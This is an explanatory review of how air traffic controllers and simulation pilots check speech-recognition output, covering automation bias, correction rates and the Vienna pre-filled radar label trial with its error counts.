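# Controller and pilot reliance on automatically transcribed communications

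## How a spoken clearance becomes an entry on a screen

Air traffic controllers direct most aircraft by voice radio, using clearances, which are instructions or permissions, for example to descend to a new altitude. Automatic speech recognition can transcribe clearances, highlight an aircraft on the controller's radar screen, or supply values for data fields that controllers otherwise fill in by hand. Ohneiser (2026), in *Multimodal Human Machine Interaction Technologies at Controller Working Positions*, dates the first work on speech recognition for air traffic control to the 1970s. Its early uses were in training, where it reduced the need for simulation pilots, who play the pilots in a simulator and enter the controller's clearances into it. More recent prototypes show the recogniser's output to controllers at work. That output is sometimes wrong, so users must decide, many times an hour,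 whether to check it against what they said or heard. Most of the evidence on how controllers handle this comes from human-in-the-loop simulations, in which real operators work simulated traffic in real time, and there is less evidence on pilots.

### Voice, readback and manual entry

For example, a controller may need a Lufthansa flight to descend from flight level 240, roughly 24,000 feet, to flight level 200. The controller presses a key to transmit and says "Lufthansa two seven victor, descend flight level two hundred". The first four words are the callsign, the aircraft's name on the radio. Many crews share one frequency, so they need the callsign to know whose clearance it is. The pilot then repeats the clearance, and the controller must listen to this readback and correct it if it differs from the clearance. Afterwards the controller watches the radar to see whether the aircraft does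 what the pilot agreed to do.

The check by ear sometimes fails. According to Ohneiser, about one in a hundred readbacks contains an unintended error, with little difference between en-route, approach and tower traffic. The figure comes from studies published between 1993 and 1996, but Ohneiser expects it still to hold roughly because the basic procedure has not changed.

None of this exchange depends on the controller's data fields. The pilot acts on the words on the radio, so the aircraft flies what the pilot heard and read back, whatever the controller's screen shows. If the pilot heard "one hundred" and read that back, and the controller missed it, the aircraft will head for 10,000 feet while the screen correctly records a clearance to 20,000. (Controllers can also send some instructions as digital messages, mainly where time is not critical, but voice remains the normal channel for the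 rest.)

Controllers enter the clearance into their computer system, which otherwise holds no record of it. They used to write on paper flight strips, one for each aircraft. Today they use electronic strips or the radar label, a small data block beside the aircraft on the screen that holds details such as its cleared altitude, speed and heading. These entries help controllers remember what each aircraft is cleared to do, and they feed software that checks for conflicts between flights or warns when an aircraft departs from its cleared level. Entry requirements vary, and Ohneiser notes that no current regulation obliges controllers to enter every instruction. Requiring this would add to their workload, which is one reason for the interest in speech recognition.

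A wrong entry can mislead anyone who plans from it, even though it does not change the aircraft's path. Suppose the Lufthansa label shows 210 although the controller said 200. A controller who relies on the label might clear a second aircraft to 200, believing the level to be free. The radar picture or a warning tool may well expose the mistake in time, but it is easiest to catch just after the entry appears, when the controller can still compare it with what was said.

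### From sound to command

*Ensuring Safety for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Automatic Speech Recognition in Air Traffic Control Environment* (Pinska-Chauvin, Helmke and colleagues, 2023) assesses the safety of two prototypes, using the Lufthansa clearance as an example. It divides the process into three steps.

The recogniser first turns the sound into words, such as "lufthansa two seven victor descend flight level two hundred". It combines a dictionary, a model of how words sound and a model of which words tend to follow one another in air traffic speech. Engineers score the result by the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. Five errors in a 25-word transmission give a rate of 20%. Ohneiser gives a range of 1% to 20% across projects, with lower rates where there was more training data and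 cleaner sound. Pilots' speech is usually harder to recognise because it comes from a noisy cockpit over a radio link. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues cite a word error rate of 4% to 11% for human transcribers, depending on the noise and on whether they may listen again.

A transcript with a low word error rate can still be unusable. Dropping the word "flight" from the example would probably do no harm, but a single wrong digit would give the wrong altitude or identify the wrong aircraft.

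The second step extracts the clearance as a machine-readable command, DLH27V DESCEND 200 FL. DLH is the code for Lufthansa, DESCEND is the type of command, 200 is the value and FL is its unit. The European rules for writing down commands cover more than 120 types, and a command may include a condition, such as applying only until a certain waypoint. All the parts have to be correct, because without the correct type, the value 200 could also be a speed or a heading.

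Software identifies callsigns much more reliably when it uses radar and flight-plan data. Controllers often shorten callsigns, and a person or program needs a list of the flights in the area to know that "four five two romeo" means Austrian 452R. The program can also use the list to correct errors. In an example from Ohneiser, the recogniser returns "austrian four five three romeo", but no such flight exists, so the program picks the nearest match, 452R. When similar callsigns are on the frequency, this correction can turn a garbled callsign into one that belongs to another aircraft, which a controller will find harder to spot than a nonsensical one.

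Before a command is displayed, a plausibility check can discard improbable results, such as two opposing headings for one aircraft, and a confidence threshold can keep doubtful callsigns off the screen. In the last step, some prototypes only highlight the aircraft whose callsign they have recognised, or list the command in a separate window. Others enter the value directly into the radar label or flight strip, which is called pre-filling.

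Designers also have to decide how an entry becomes valid. Under explicit confirmation, it takes effect only when the person accepts it. Under automatic acceptance, it takes effect after a set time unless the person rejects or changes it. Automatic acceptance saves a click for every correct entry, but it also lets an error enter the record when nobody acts.

### Wrong, missing and uncaught

Faults in any of these steps can produce a wrong recognition or a missing one. In a wrong recognition, the screen shows a command or callsign that nobody said, such as 210 instead of 200. In a missing recognition, the system shows nothing for something that was said. The Lufthansa label then still shows 240, the previous clearance, and looks like any other valid label. A missing recognition is harder to notice because the controller has to remember that a change was due, whereas a wrong value appears as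 something new, often in a special colour. A mistaken callsign can cause both faults at once, with an entry missing from one aircraft's label and a false entry in another's.

Three rates describe the system's performance, each as a percentage of the commands given. The recognition rate covers commands the system gets fully right, the error rate covers wrong recognitions, and the rejection rate covers missed commands. They need not add up to 100%, because the system can also add commands that nobody gave. If a controller gives four commands and the system gets three right, misses one and adds one, the recognition rate is 75% and the other two are 25% each. Designers can reduce wrong entries by setting a stricter confidence threshold, but the system will then miss more commands.

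An uncaught error is a wrong or missing entry that the user does not correct. A recognition rate alone cannot predict how many there will be, because the number also depends on the user. Judging that number requires a comparison with manual entry, because people who type every clearance also forget some and mistype others. In a trial with Vienna approach controllers, more entries stayed wrong with manual input than with pre-filling.

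Even a perfect recogniser would reproduce some mistakes. If the controller means 210 but says 200, the correct output is 200. The label then matches the radio call but not the plan, and reading it may be the controller's first chance to notice the slip.

### Automation bias, complacency and disuse

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, had named these lapses long before radar labels were pre-filled. Automation bias means following an automatic output, or failing to act because the system gave no prompt, without checking other available information. A controller who accepts 210 a few seconds after saying 200 makes an error of commission, while one who leaves the old 240 in place because nothing on the screen prompted a change makes an error of omission.

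A complacent operator assumes that the system is working and monitors it less than its reliability warrants. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias, and concluded that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Complacency affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. This is a concern in air traffic control, where the next aircraft may call before the controller has checked the last entry.

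Controllers can check a pre-filled label against their own memory because they spoke the clearance it is meant to record. Many other supervisors of automation lack this advantage. A pilot who doubts a computed value, for example, has to consult another instrument. The controller's check takes only a glance and a moment's recall, but the controller may forget the clearance within the next two transmissions.

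People can also rely on an aid too little, which the literature calls disuse. A controller who retypes every value, or rejects correct entries after a few bad experiences, does work the aid could have saved. Trials that count only the errors left in the labels can miss this, because someone who ignores the recogniser and types everything carefully may leave very few errors.

An uncorrected error does not prove automation bias, because the controller may have seen the wrong value and thought it unimportant, or meant to fix it and been interrupted. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what the controller looked at and did before the error became permanent.

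### Measuring reliance

The plainest measure is the correction rate, the share of the system's wrong and missing entries that the person puts right. To obtain it, researchers transcribe the transmissions, work out what each label should have contained and compare that with what the controller left there. The result fits into a simple formula:

share of entries left wrong = share not correctly filled × (1 − correction rate)

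Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues report that in the Vienna trial the system failed to fill 7.5% of entries correctly and 3.4% stayed wrong, which implies a correction rate of about 55%. This estimate assumes that nobody changed a correct entry to a wrong one. It also combines wrong and missing entries, which people may catch at different rates. If *e* is the share of wrong entries and *r* the share of missing ones, with correction rates *c*ₑ and *c*ᵣ, the share left wrong is *e*(1 − *c*ₑ) + *r*(1 − *c*ᵣ).

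As the recogniser improves, users may correct a smaller share of its errors, because they meet fewer of them and get used to not checking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system gets 5% of entries wrong or misses them, and users correct 60% of these errors. Errors then remain in 2% of entries. If a better system has an error rate of 3% but its users correct only 20% of the errors, 2.4% remain.

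Other measures help to explain a correction rate. Eye trackers record where a person looks, which Ohneiser describes as a proxy for attention. A controller who never looked near a label cannot have checked it, although one who did look may not have taken in the value. Under explicit confirmation, the time a controller takes to accept an entry is also useful, because a very quick click leaves little time to read. Automatic acceptance removes this clue, since there is no click to distinguish a controller who read the entry and agreed with it from one who never saw it.

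Planting errors is the cleanest way to test reliance. The experimenter inserts a known fault at a known moment, such as a wrong or missing level, and records whether and how fast each participant reacts. This ensures that everyone faces the same faults, which might not happen with natural recognition errors. The faults have to be rare, or participants will start to look for them and behave differently than they would at work. The experimenter also needs to track changes to correct entries, since needless ones would point to disuse.

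Many trials instead ask participants how much they trust the system, often using the SHAPE Automation Trust Index, a short questionnaire that controllers fill in after a simulation run. Ohneiser warns that their answers may reflect the last part of the run, or its most intense phases, more than the average. A more basic problem is that the questionnaire measures trust, which is an attitude, rather than how people actually rely on the system. Participants also cannot report errors they overlooked.

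In a survey about cockpit automation in general, not speech recognition, airline pilots gave conflicting accounts of how well crews check their systems. *Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010) drew on answers from 273 pilots at one major airline, all experienced in highly automated aircraft. Many said they deliberately read mode changes aloud, confirmed entries with the other pilot, or assumed that the autopilot would miss its altitude. "I use automation but I don't trust it," one wrote. But a pilot with 36 years in high-performance jets, who examined colleagues on the job, said most of those he flew with did not back up the automation with raw instrument data. Both accounts may be honest, and deciding between them would take recordings of what crews checked in flight, which the survey did not collect.

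## The Vienna approach trial: controllers checking pre-filled radar labels

A trial with detailed recordings gives better evidence than a survey of how often controllers check an automatic system. In autumn 2022, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Austro Control, Austria's air traffic control provider, had twelve approach controllers handle simulated arrivals to Vienna with and without pre-filled radar labels. In *Validating Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Pre-Filling Radar Labels*, Ahrenhold, Helmke and colleagues (2023) compared the labels with what the controllers had said. Labels were more accurate with pre-filling, even though controllers left around half of the system's mistakes uncorrected.

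### Two earlier trials

DLR had already tried pre-filling in 2015, in a simulation of the Düsseldorf approach. According to Ohneiser, the recogniser got more than 95% of commands right and fewer than 2% wrong. With pre-filling, controllers spent about a third as long clicking in the labels, and the number of labels that didn't match the spoken clearances fell by up to half. Each aircraft also spent 77 seconds less in the approach area, which Ohneiser attributes to controllers having more attention to spare. Automatic acceptance also dates from this work, and Ohneiser says it came from the controllers' feedback.

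The next trial went badly, mainly because of the recogniser. *Reducing Controller Workload by Automatic Speech Recognition Assisted Radar Label Maintenance*, by Kleinert, Helmke and colleagues, describes tests in 2019 with four controllers from Prague and two from Vienna. The recogniser was a commercial product with a standard British English model that had not been adapted to Czech or Austrian accents. It got between 31% and 82% of commands right, depending on the controller. A plausibility check then cut the error rate from 14.7–22.6% to 4.8–6.6%. Controllers did not have to confirm correct values, but the researchers told them to change wrong ones.

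Even in medium traffic, these corrections took up too much of the controllers' attention. Kleinert and colleagues ranked the failures by how much work each caused. When the system recognised nothing, the controller entered the value by hand, as usual. When it entered a wrong value, the controller had to notice the error before correcting it. A command in the wrong aircraft's label was the worst case, because the controller had to delete it, find the right aircraft and enter the command again. Kleinert and colleagues concluded that "no recognition is better than a wrong recognition".

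Delays also caused trouble, because the recogniser started work only when the controller released the transmit key. Values sometimes appeared so late that controllers thought the system had missed the clearance and began to enter it themselves, and the recognised value then arrived in the same label. The controllers were responding sensibly to a label that had not changed, though an observer might mistake this for disuse. For the Vienna trial, DLR used a recogniser from a European research project, and this recogniser processed the words while the controller was still speaking.

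### How the Vienna trial worked

The twelve controllers had between one and twenty years of experience. Each worked alone, guiding arrivals to a single runway while up to five simulation pilots answered on the radio. After a training run in lighter traffic, each controller completed four 35-minute runs, two with 30 arrivals an hour and two with 42. At each traffic level, they had pre-filling in one run and entered all values by mouse in the other. Seven controllers began with pre-filling and five without. The researchers had planned an even split, but they had to repeat one run because of a data fault.

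When the system recognised a clearance, its values appeared in purple in the aircraft's label. The top line of the label showed a green button for accepting all the purple values and a yellow one for rejecting them. To change a single value, the controller opened a drop-down menu. Accepted values turned light green, like every other clearance on the screen. If the controller did nothing for ten seconds, the values took effect.

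After ten seconds, a wrong value looked the same as a right one. The timer made no difference to clearances the system missed, because no purple value appeared for them. In the 14 hours of runs with pre-filling, controllers gave 6,384 commands that belonged in a label, or about one every eight seconds. They often gave several commands in one transmission, but a controller could still easily be talking to the next aircraft before the previous timer ran out.

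The ten-second period came from the earlier trials. The researchers did not compare it with other settings, so their results cannot show whether a longer period or explicit confirmation would have left fewer errors.

The recogniser had a word error rate of 3.1%, ranging from 0.7% for one controller to 8.2% for another. It got 92.5% of label commands right and 2.4% wrong, and it missed the remaining 5.1%. Much of this performance depended on information about which aircraft were in the area. Without it, the recognition rate for complete commands would have dropped from 92.1% to 66.9%, and the error rate would have risen from 2.8% to 22.1%.

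The recogniser also ran in the background when controllers had no pre-filling, so the 92.5% covers both kinds of run. Controllers spoke slightly more clearly when the system was filling in their labels, with a word error rate of 3.05% compared with 3.20% in the other runs. Kleinert and colleagues mention a similar effect in the Düsseldorf work, where controllers moved towards the phrases the system knew because they benefited from doing so.

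### Counting the errors left in the labels

An observer cannot reliably count label errors in real time, because they would have to understand each transmission, work out the correct entry and compare it with the screen within seconds. Ahrenhold and colleagues expected such a count to be off by about 1%, which is too much when the errors amount to only a few per cent.

They used a replay instead. The simulator had recorded every mouse click that changed a label. After the trial, staff transcribed all the controllers' transmissions and wrote down the commands in them by hand. The researchers fed these commands into the software that fills the labels to produce the correct contents of every cell at every moment. A program then compared these with what the labels had actually held. If someone found a mistake in the hand-written commands, the researchers could correct it and rerun the comparison.

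The first comparison found errors in 11.6% of entries without pre-filling and 3.4% with it. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues report the same percentages, but they attribute the 11.6% to 617 wrong or missing entries out of 6,320, which is only 9.8%. The 11.6% does match, to within rounding, the detailed table from Ahrenhold and colleagues, whose rows add up to 628 missing and 108 additional entries without pre-filling, a total of 736 out of 6,317. With pre-filling, the rows add up to 147 missing and 72 additional entries, a total of 219 out of 6,384, or 3.4%.

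This first count overstated the controllers' errors. If the spoken speed was 250 knots and the label held 240, it recorded two errors, a missing 250 and an additional 240. It also required an entry of 2,600 feet, the altitude at which aircraft join the final approach, although controllers do not give that altitude separately after clearing an aircraft for the approach. Finally, it required a heading entry whenever a heading was given together with an approach clearance, although Austro Control's controllers would not enter the heading in that case.

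Ahrenhold and colleagues corrected these points and counted again. Without pre-filling, 380 entries were missing and 65 were additional, or 7.0% of 6,317. With pre-filling, 130 were missing and 68 were additional, or 3.1% of 6,384. The number of errors with pre-filling hardly changed, but its advantage shrank from a factor of more than three to a little over two. The paper's conclusion still gives 11% and 4%, as does Ohneiser, although the recount is the fairer comparison.

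| Label entry | Commands, without / with pre-filling | Missing, without / with | Additional, without / with | Recognition rate with pre-filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 1,950 / 1,978 | 58 / 19 | 11 / 15 | 95% |
| Speed | 1,102 / 1,183 | 70 / 17 | 15 / 2 | 89% |
| Heading | 936 / 894 | 108 / 13 | 4 / 10 | 94% |
| Waypoint | 598 / 604 | 29 / 18 | 11 / 24 | 87% |
| Arrival route | 301 / 289 | 90 / 22 | 11 / 1 | 88% |
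| Descent rate | 63 / 64 | 13 / 6 | 2 / 0 | 74% |
| Approach clearance or frequency change | 1,367 / 1,372 | 13 / 34 | 12 / 15 | 92% |
| Total | 6,317 / 6,384 | 380 / 130 | 65 / 68 | |

(The counts include a small correction for the order of the runs, so the rows can differ from the totals by one.)

Even the recount may overstate the benefit of pre-filling, because the trial required controllers to enter every clearance, which they do not do at work. Austro Control's controllers leave arrival routes out of their everyday system, and Ahrenhold and colleagues give the same explanation for the missing headings. Arrival routes and headings account for 198 of the 380 entries that were missing without pre-filling. If both are excluded, errors remain in 4.6% of entries without pre-filling and 2.9% with it, still an improvement of more than a third. Part of that improvement comes from speeds, which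 controllers do enter at work. They failed to enter 70 speeds correctly by hand, probably because they were busy, and only 17 with pre-filling.

### How many mistakes controllers corrected

Ahrenhold and colleagues acknowledge that controllers did not correct everything, and Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues say that they put right only half of what the system had failed to fill in. The first count gives the correction rate of about 55% already mentioned, and the recount gives a slightly higher one, *c*:

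3.1% = 7.5% × (1 − *c*), so *c* ≈ 59%

The system failed to fill in about 479 of the 6,384 entries correctly, and 198 were still wrong or missing at the end.

These figures allow a rough comparison. The system alone, with every entry accepted unchecked, would have left 7.5% of entries wrong or missing, while controllers left 7.0% when they filled in the labels by hand and 3.1% when they checked the system's entries. On the recount, pre-filling was more accurate than manual entry only because controllers checked it.

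The click counts suggest that controllers corrected fewer than the 281 of 479 failures that the formula implies. Correcting 281 failures should have taken a similar number of manual entries, but controllers entered only 126 values by hand in the runs with pre-filling, compared with 5,367 in the runs without.

The gap is clearest for speeds. The system recognized 89% of the 1,183 speed commands, so it must have failed on about 130. Controllers entered 34 speeds by hand and only 19 errors remained, which leaves about 77 failures to explain. Controllers may have rejected some wrong values, which the click count would not include. They also repeated some clearances when a pilot did not answer, and the system may have recognized those the second time. In other cases the label may have been right, because a command can fail the recognition test on a detail that the label does not show.

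If the 126 manual entries were the only corrections, the correction rate would be 126 out of 324, or 39%. The true rate is probably between 39% and 59%. Either way, controllers left a large share of the system's mistakes uncorrected, even though they knew that the researchers were testing the system.

### Missing and additional entries

Pre-filling cut the number of missing entries by two thirds but left the number of additional ones almost unchanged, at 65 without it and 68 with it. The drop in missing entries supports the conclusion that pre-filling makes up for forgetfulness. When controllers make entries by hand, one is missing whenever they forget it or decide not to bother, whereas the system fills in most entries automatically. Missing entries would therefore fall even if nobody checked the labels. The steady number of additional entries does not, however, establish that controllers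 accepted the system's wrong values.

The second half does not follow, because the additional entries do not include every wrong entry. In the recount, a label that shows 240 instead of 250 counts as a missing 250. Only values with no matching clearance count as additional, such as one that landed in another aircraft's label. In the first count, which listed replaced values as both missing and additional, additional entries did fall, from 108 to 72.

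Although the total was steady, additional speeds fell from 15 to 2 and additional routes from 11 to 1, while additional waypoints rose from 11 to 24 and additional headings from 4 to 10. Waypoints are names, and the system recognised them less well than altitudes or headings. It seems to have introduced waypoint errors that controllers would not have made by hand, and they did not remove all of them.

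The share of each kind of mistake that controllers caught can still be roughly estimated. An error rate of 2.4% means about 153 wrong commands, and at least 68 wrong values stayed in the labels, so controllers removed at most 56%. The system missed about 326 commands, and no more than 130 entries were still missing, so at least 60% of these gaps were filled. One would expect controllers to catch more of the wrong values, since a purple value attracts more attention than a missing one. But repeated clearances could have filled some gaps without any checking, and the recognition rates and label counts do not measure quite the same thing. The estimates do not support the idea that colour made wrong values easy to catch, but they do not rule it out.

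### Entries that controllers could not see

Pre-filling made the labels worse for one kind of entry. Approach clearances and frequency changes appeared in the fourth line of the label, which was visible only while the mouse pointer was over it. The number of these entries that were missing rose from 13 without pre-filling to 34 with it. Ahrenhold and colleagues calculated a 2.9% probability of such a result by chance, and they attribute the difference to their experimental design.

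A simple explanation is that controllers who enter a frequency change by hand have to open the fourth line, so they see what is in it. With pre-filling, they only need to open it to check. A controller who does not move the mouse to open the line cannot notice a gap there, however carefully they check the visible lines.

The other rows of the table partly support this. Of the roughly 110 approach clearances and frequency changes that the system failed on, 34 (31%) were still missing at the end, compared with 19% of the altitudes and 13% of the speeds it failed on. Arrival routes do not fit the pattern. They were in plain view, but about 63% of those the system failed on stayed missing, presumably because controllers did not consider them important. Timing may also matter, since approach clearances and frequency changes come near the end of an aircraft's time with the approach controller,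 who then has little further use for the label. Separating these influences would require showing the same entries to one group of controllers in a visible line and to another group in a hidden one.

### Time, workload and trust

Pre-filling cut the time controllers spent entering or correcting clearances from about 15 minutes per hour to about half a minute. *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Radar Label Maintenance Support Increases Safety* (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, 2023), the first publication on the trial, reported totals of 12,800 seconds without pre-filling and 405 seconds with it, each over 14 hours of simulation. The later journal version, *Safety and Workload Benefits of Automatic Speech Understanding for Radar Label Updates* (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, 2024), gives 12,700 seconds instead of 12,800.

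Comparing these totals leaves out the time needed to check the purple values. In the journal version, which includes that time, the saving is still more than a third, a much more realistic estimate of the benefit than a factor of 30. A saving of that size leaves at most about 8,000 seconds for checking, or roughly 1.3 seconds per entry, which is long enough to read a number and compare it with a clearance just given.

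Controllers also felt less busy. They rated their workload from 1 to 5 every five minutes, and the average fell from 3.26 to 2.87 with 42 arrivals an hour, but only from 2.48 to 2.39 with 30. In questionnaires after each run, they reported less effort and physical demand, but the drop in mental demand was too small to rule out chance.

Practice affected these answers more than pre-filling did. Controllers rated how hard they had to work on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average in medium traffic fell from 5.50 after their first run to 3.42 after their second. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting half the difference from every first run and adding it to every second one, which raised the estimated benefit of pre-filling on that question from 0.58 to 0.93 points. The method assumes that all controllers improved by the same amount. The correction matters much less for the label errors,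 where it changed no count by more than 1.3.

In one question directly about checking, controllers rated how much effort they needed to recognise a mismatch between the available data and the traffic picture. They reported slightly more effort with pre-filling, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, with a 6.9% probability that the difference arose by chance. This is weak evidence, because Ahrenhold and colleagues asked many questions and a few such differences would be expected by chance. Still, the result fits the change in the controllers' job from entering values to looking for the occasional wrong one.

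A second task measured spare capacity more objectively. For ten minutes in each run, controllers could use a separate touch screen to play a version of the Stroop test, in which a colour word such as "red" appears in a different colour and the player must name the colour of the letters. They were to play only when the traffic allowed. With pre-filling, the average number of correct answers rose from 19.9 to 34.2 in heavy traffic and from 34.3 to 47.8 in medium traffic.

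Most of this gain must come from the entries that controllers no longer had to make. But some of it could come from labels they did not check, and the score does not separate the two. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency under this same condition, when tasks compete with each other. Comparing uncaught errors during those ten minutes with those in the rest of the run would help, but Ahrenhold and colleagues do not report this comparison.

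Controllers' trust, measured with the SHAPE index on a seven-point scale, was 0.82 points higher with pre-filling. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues convert the score to 8.8 out of 10. Most of the increase came from controllers finding the system more useful and feeling more confident working with it. Their ratings of its reliability and accuracy barely changed, and those differences could easily be due to chance. This seems a reasonable judgement of a system that failed on one command in thirteen, with no sign of blind trust.

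Trust rose more in heavy traffic (1.12 points) than in medium traffic (0.48 points, not statistically significant). Ahrenhold and colleagues suggest that controllers had time to explore the system in medium traffic, but in heavy traffic they had less time for doubts and had to use it as it was. If so, trust rose more when controllers had less time to check the labels. The published error counts combine both traffic levels, so they cannot show whether controllers also missed more errors in heavy traffic.

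### What the trial did not measure

Ahrenhold and colleagues compared the final labels with the speech, but they did not report what controllers looked at. They mention eye tracking only as a possible future remedy. It is therefore unclear which remaining errors controllers overlooked and which they noticed but did not correct.

They did not plant errors either. Word error rates ranged from 0.7% to 8.2%, so some controllers must have met far more mistakes than others. A controller whose speech the system recognized almost perfectly would have had little reason to keep checking. Breaking down the uncaught errors by controller could show whether such controllers checked less, but the paper gives only totals.

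Ahrenhold and colleagues also do not report how many values controllers accepted with a click and how many timed out under the ten-second rule. A manual entry took about 2.4 seconds on average, so the 126 manual entries in the runs with pre-filling would have taken about 300 of the 405 seconds of entry time. The remaining 105 seconds or so are far too few for thousands of clicks on the green button. Either controllers mostly let the timer run, or the 405 seconds do not include those clicks.

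The simulation also had no departures, emergencies, closed runways or bad weather, and controllers used a prototype display that differed from the one they use in Vienna. The unfamiliar display may have made manual entry slower and less accurate, which would make pre-filling look better by comparison. Pre-filling could help less in an emergency, because clearances become less standard and harder for the software to recognise when the controller has least time to check them.

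Each controller used pre-filling for only 70 minutes, apart from the training run. The trial therefore cannot show how they would behave after a year, when they might know which mistakes to expect or might have stopped checking the labels.

The researchers also did not report what the remaining errors led to. The 198 errors with pre-filling amount to about 14 an hour, compared with 32 without it. Ahrenhold and colleagues argue that existing tools, such as alerts for conflicts or for aircraft that leave their cleared level, would prevent anything critical. That is plausible, but some of these tools use the cleared values in the label, and the trial did not test whether they would catch an error in those values. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues used the same simulation in their hazard analysis.

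### Use in daily operations

The published work describes no control centre that uses pre-filled labels with live traffic. Ahrenhold et al. (2023) and Pinska-Chauvin et al. (2023) wrote that the technology was not yet in operation, although Pinska-Chauvin et al. considered it ready for industrial development. In May 2024 DLR licensed its speech-understanding technology to EML Speech Technology, a company in Heidelberg (*DLR grants license for AI-based speech understanding to technology company EML*, Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2024). The licence is a step towards a product that control centres could buy.

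In his thesis, submitted in December 2024 and defended in April 2026, Ohneiser writes that speech recognition and similar technologies "can hardly be found" at controllers' workstations, but calls them ready for operational use. Live use would show whether controllers keep checking pre-filled labels once the labels are routine, which 70 minutes in a simulator cannot show.

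## Simulation pilots who had to confirm recognised commands

In a series of experiments after the Vienna trial, DLR required simulation pilots to click on a recognised command before it reached the simulated aircraft. In Vienna, a recognised value had taken effect after ten seconds if the controller did nothing. *Supporting Simulation Pilots by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Helmke, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) reports on 107 runs with 18 controllers between August 2023 and April 2024. In the final campaign, the simulation pilots corrected about 73% of the system's failures. The corresponding figure in Vienna was between 39% and 59%.

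### Two people playing all the pilots

Simulated aircraft follow whatever the simulation pilots enter. If a simulation pilot reads back level 320 correctly but enters 330, the controller sees the aircraft climb to the wrong level. A wrong label in Vienna had no such effect on the traffic.

Playing the pilots takes a lot of people. DLR had needed four simulation pilots for a single controller in earlier trials with very heavy traffic. Some training simulators do without them, and developers are still working on the idea. *ASTRA* (2026), from the Republic of Singapore Air Force, describes a simulator in which software plays the pilots. Its recogniser, adapted to local speech, has a word error rate of 23.45%, while off-the-shelf systems reached as much as 107.8% on Singaporean-accented speech. (The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors.)

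According to Helmke and colleagues, full automation suits trainees, who have to use standard phrases, but recognition gets much worse with experienced controllers, who sometimes depart from those phrases. Full automation also removes the person who could correct a mistake. DLR therefore kept its simulation pilots but tried to use two instead of four, each with only a few hours of training.

Two simulation pilots were enough for all 107 runs, but only 36 of those runs relied on voice throughout, which weakens the result. The experiments mainly tested a digital assistant for controllers, who were handling high-altitude traffic over northern Germany. In the 51 runs with the assistant, controllers sent most clearances as digital messages and spoke only in special cases, such as a sick passenger. The other 20 runs were for training.

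### What the simulation pilots saw

The screen showed a flight strip for each aircraft, and one simulation pilot often handled more than six aircraft. When the system recognised a callsign, a white frame appeared around that aircraft's strip, so the simulation pilot didn't have to search for it. The recognised command appeared inside the strip in the form the simulator needed, for example "QSY 134.710" for a change to frequency 134.710.

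The simulation pilot could then accept all the commands recognised for that aircraft with a green check mark, reject them all with a red cross, or open them for editing with a yellow button, for instance to change one digit of the frequency.

The bottom of the screen showed the controller's last five transmissions as text. Helmke and colleagues say this spared the simulation pilots many requests to "say again", even when the system had found no command. The text is only partly useful for checking the command, though, because both come from the same recogniser. If the recogniser turns "three two zero" into "three three zero", the text and the command will both show the wrong level.

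The text can reveal mistakes the software makes when it extracts the command from the words. In 2023 the software could not split "descend flight level three two zero one thousand four hundred" into a level of 320 and a descent rate of 1,400 feet per minute, which anyone reading the words could do easily.

### Accuracy in the three campaigns

DLR reused its Vienna recogniser without retraining it, although the new airspace had more than 580 waypoint names and 17 control station names that were new to the recogniser. At first it failed to recognise even "maastricht", which controllers said often because it was the name of their centre. It transcribed "Pobeda nine one four maastricht hello identified" as "commuter nine one for now transition low identified". The researchers then made the software favour a list of local words, which raised the recognition rate for "maastricht" from 0% to 95%.

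Recognition of waypoints improved much less. The system recognised 18.0% of clearances to fly direct to a waypoint in 2023 and 40.9% in April 2024. Its error rate for these clearances also rose, from 8.2% to 19.3%, because it offered a waypoint in many cases where it would previously have shown nothing.

In March 2024 a wrong setting made the voice recordings noisy. The word error rate rose to 21.6%, and the callsign recognition rate fell to 80.7%, from about 95% in the other two campaigns. Helmke and colleagues say the simulation pilots had no real support from the system in these runs.

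| Campaign | Runs | Controllers | Commands to enter | Word error rate | Recognition rate | Entries left wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August–September 2023 | 28 | 6 | 1,356 | 8.1% | 65.8% | 7% |
| March 2024 | 27 | 4 | 665 | 21.6% | 50.5% | 9–10% |
| April 2024 | 52 | 8 | 2,175 | 9.7% | 79.6% | 4.5% |
| All | 107 | 18 | 4,196 | 11.5% | 70.5% | |

The word error rate was slightly better in 2023 than in April 2024, yet the system recognised far fewer commands in 2023. The recognition rates in the table make the system look worse than it did to the simulation pilots. A controller who names both the next station and its frequency gives two commands, but the simulation pilot makes only one entry. Some mistakes also had no effect. If the system mistook a climb for a descent but got the level right, the aircraft still went the right way, because the simulator needed only the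 level. Counted by entries, the system got 83.6% right in 2023 (902 of 1,079) and 85.1% in April 2024, a small improvement.

### How many failures they corrected

Helmke and colleagues compared the simulation pilots' entries with manual transcripts of the controllers' speech. A wrong output counted as corrected if the simulation pilot made the right entry within 30 seconds. If the system had shown nothing, the simulation pilot had 60 seconds to make the entry.

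In April 2024 the system produced 283 wrong or missing outputs, and 77 errors remained after the time limits. The simulation pilots had therefore corrected at least 206:

correction rate = 206 / 283 ≈ 73%

The 206 include cases in which the system output a command that no one had given and the simulation pilot rightly ignored it. The 77 remaining errors are 4.5% of all entries, which implies a total of about 1,700 entries. The simulation pilots may have caused some of these errors themselves. For example, entering a new level in the simulator deleted any climb or descent rate given earlier, and simulation pilots sometimes entered a rate of their own choosing instead.

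The 77 errors over 52 runs average about 1.5 per run, which Helmke and colleagues call "less dramatic". But the 22 runs with the digital assistant contained little speech, so the average for runs conducted by voice must have been higher.

The system's failures differed in how often they occurred and how easily a person could correct them. In April 2024, waypoints made up 37.5% of failures (about 106 cases), altitudes 31.4% (about 89) and handovers to the next controller 20.5% (about 58). Of the 186 waypoint failures counted across the campaigns, the system showed nothing in 146, a wrong waypoint in 32, and a waypoint that nobody had mentioned in 8.

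Simulation pilots often ignored waypoint clearances because they didn't understand the names. When they missed a handover, the aircraft stayed on their screen longer than necessary, which made their own work harder.

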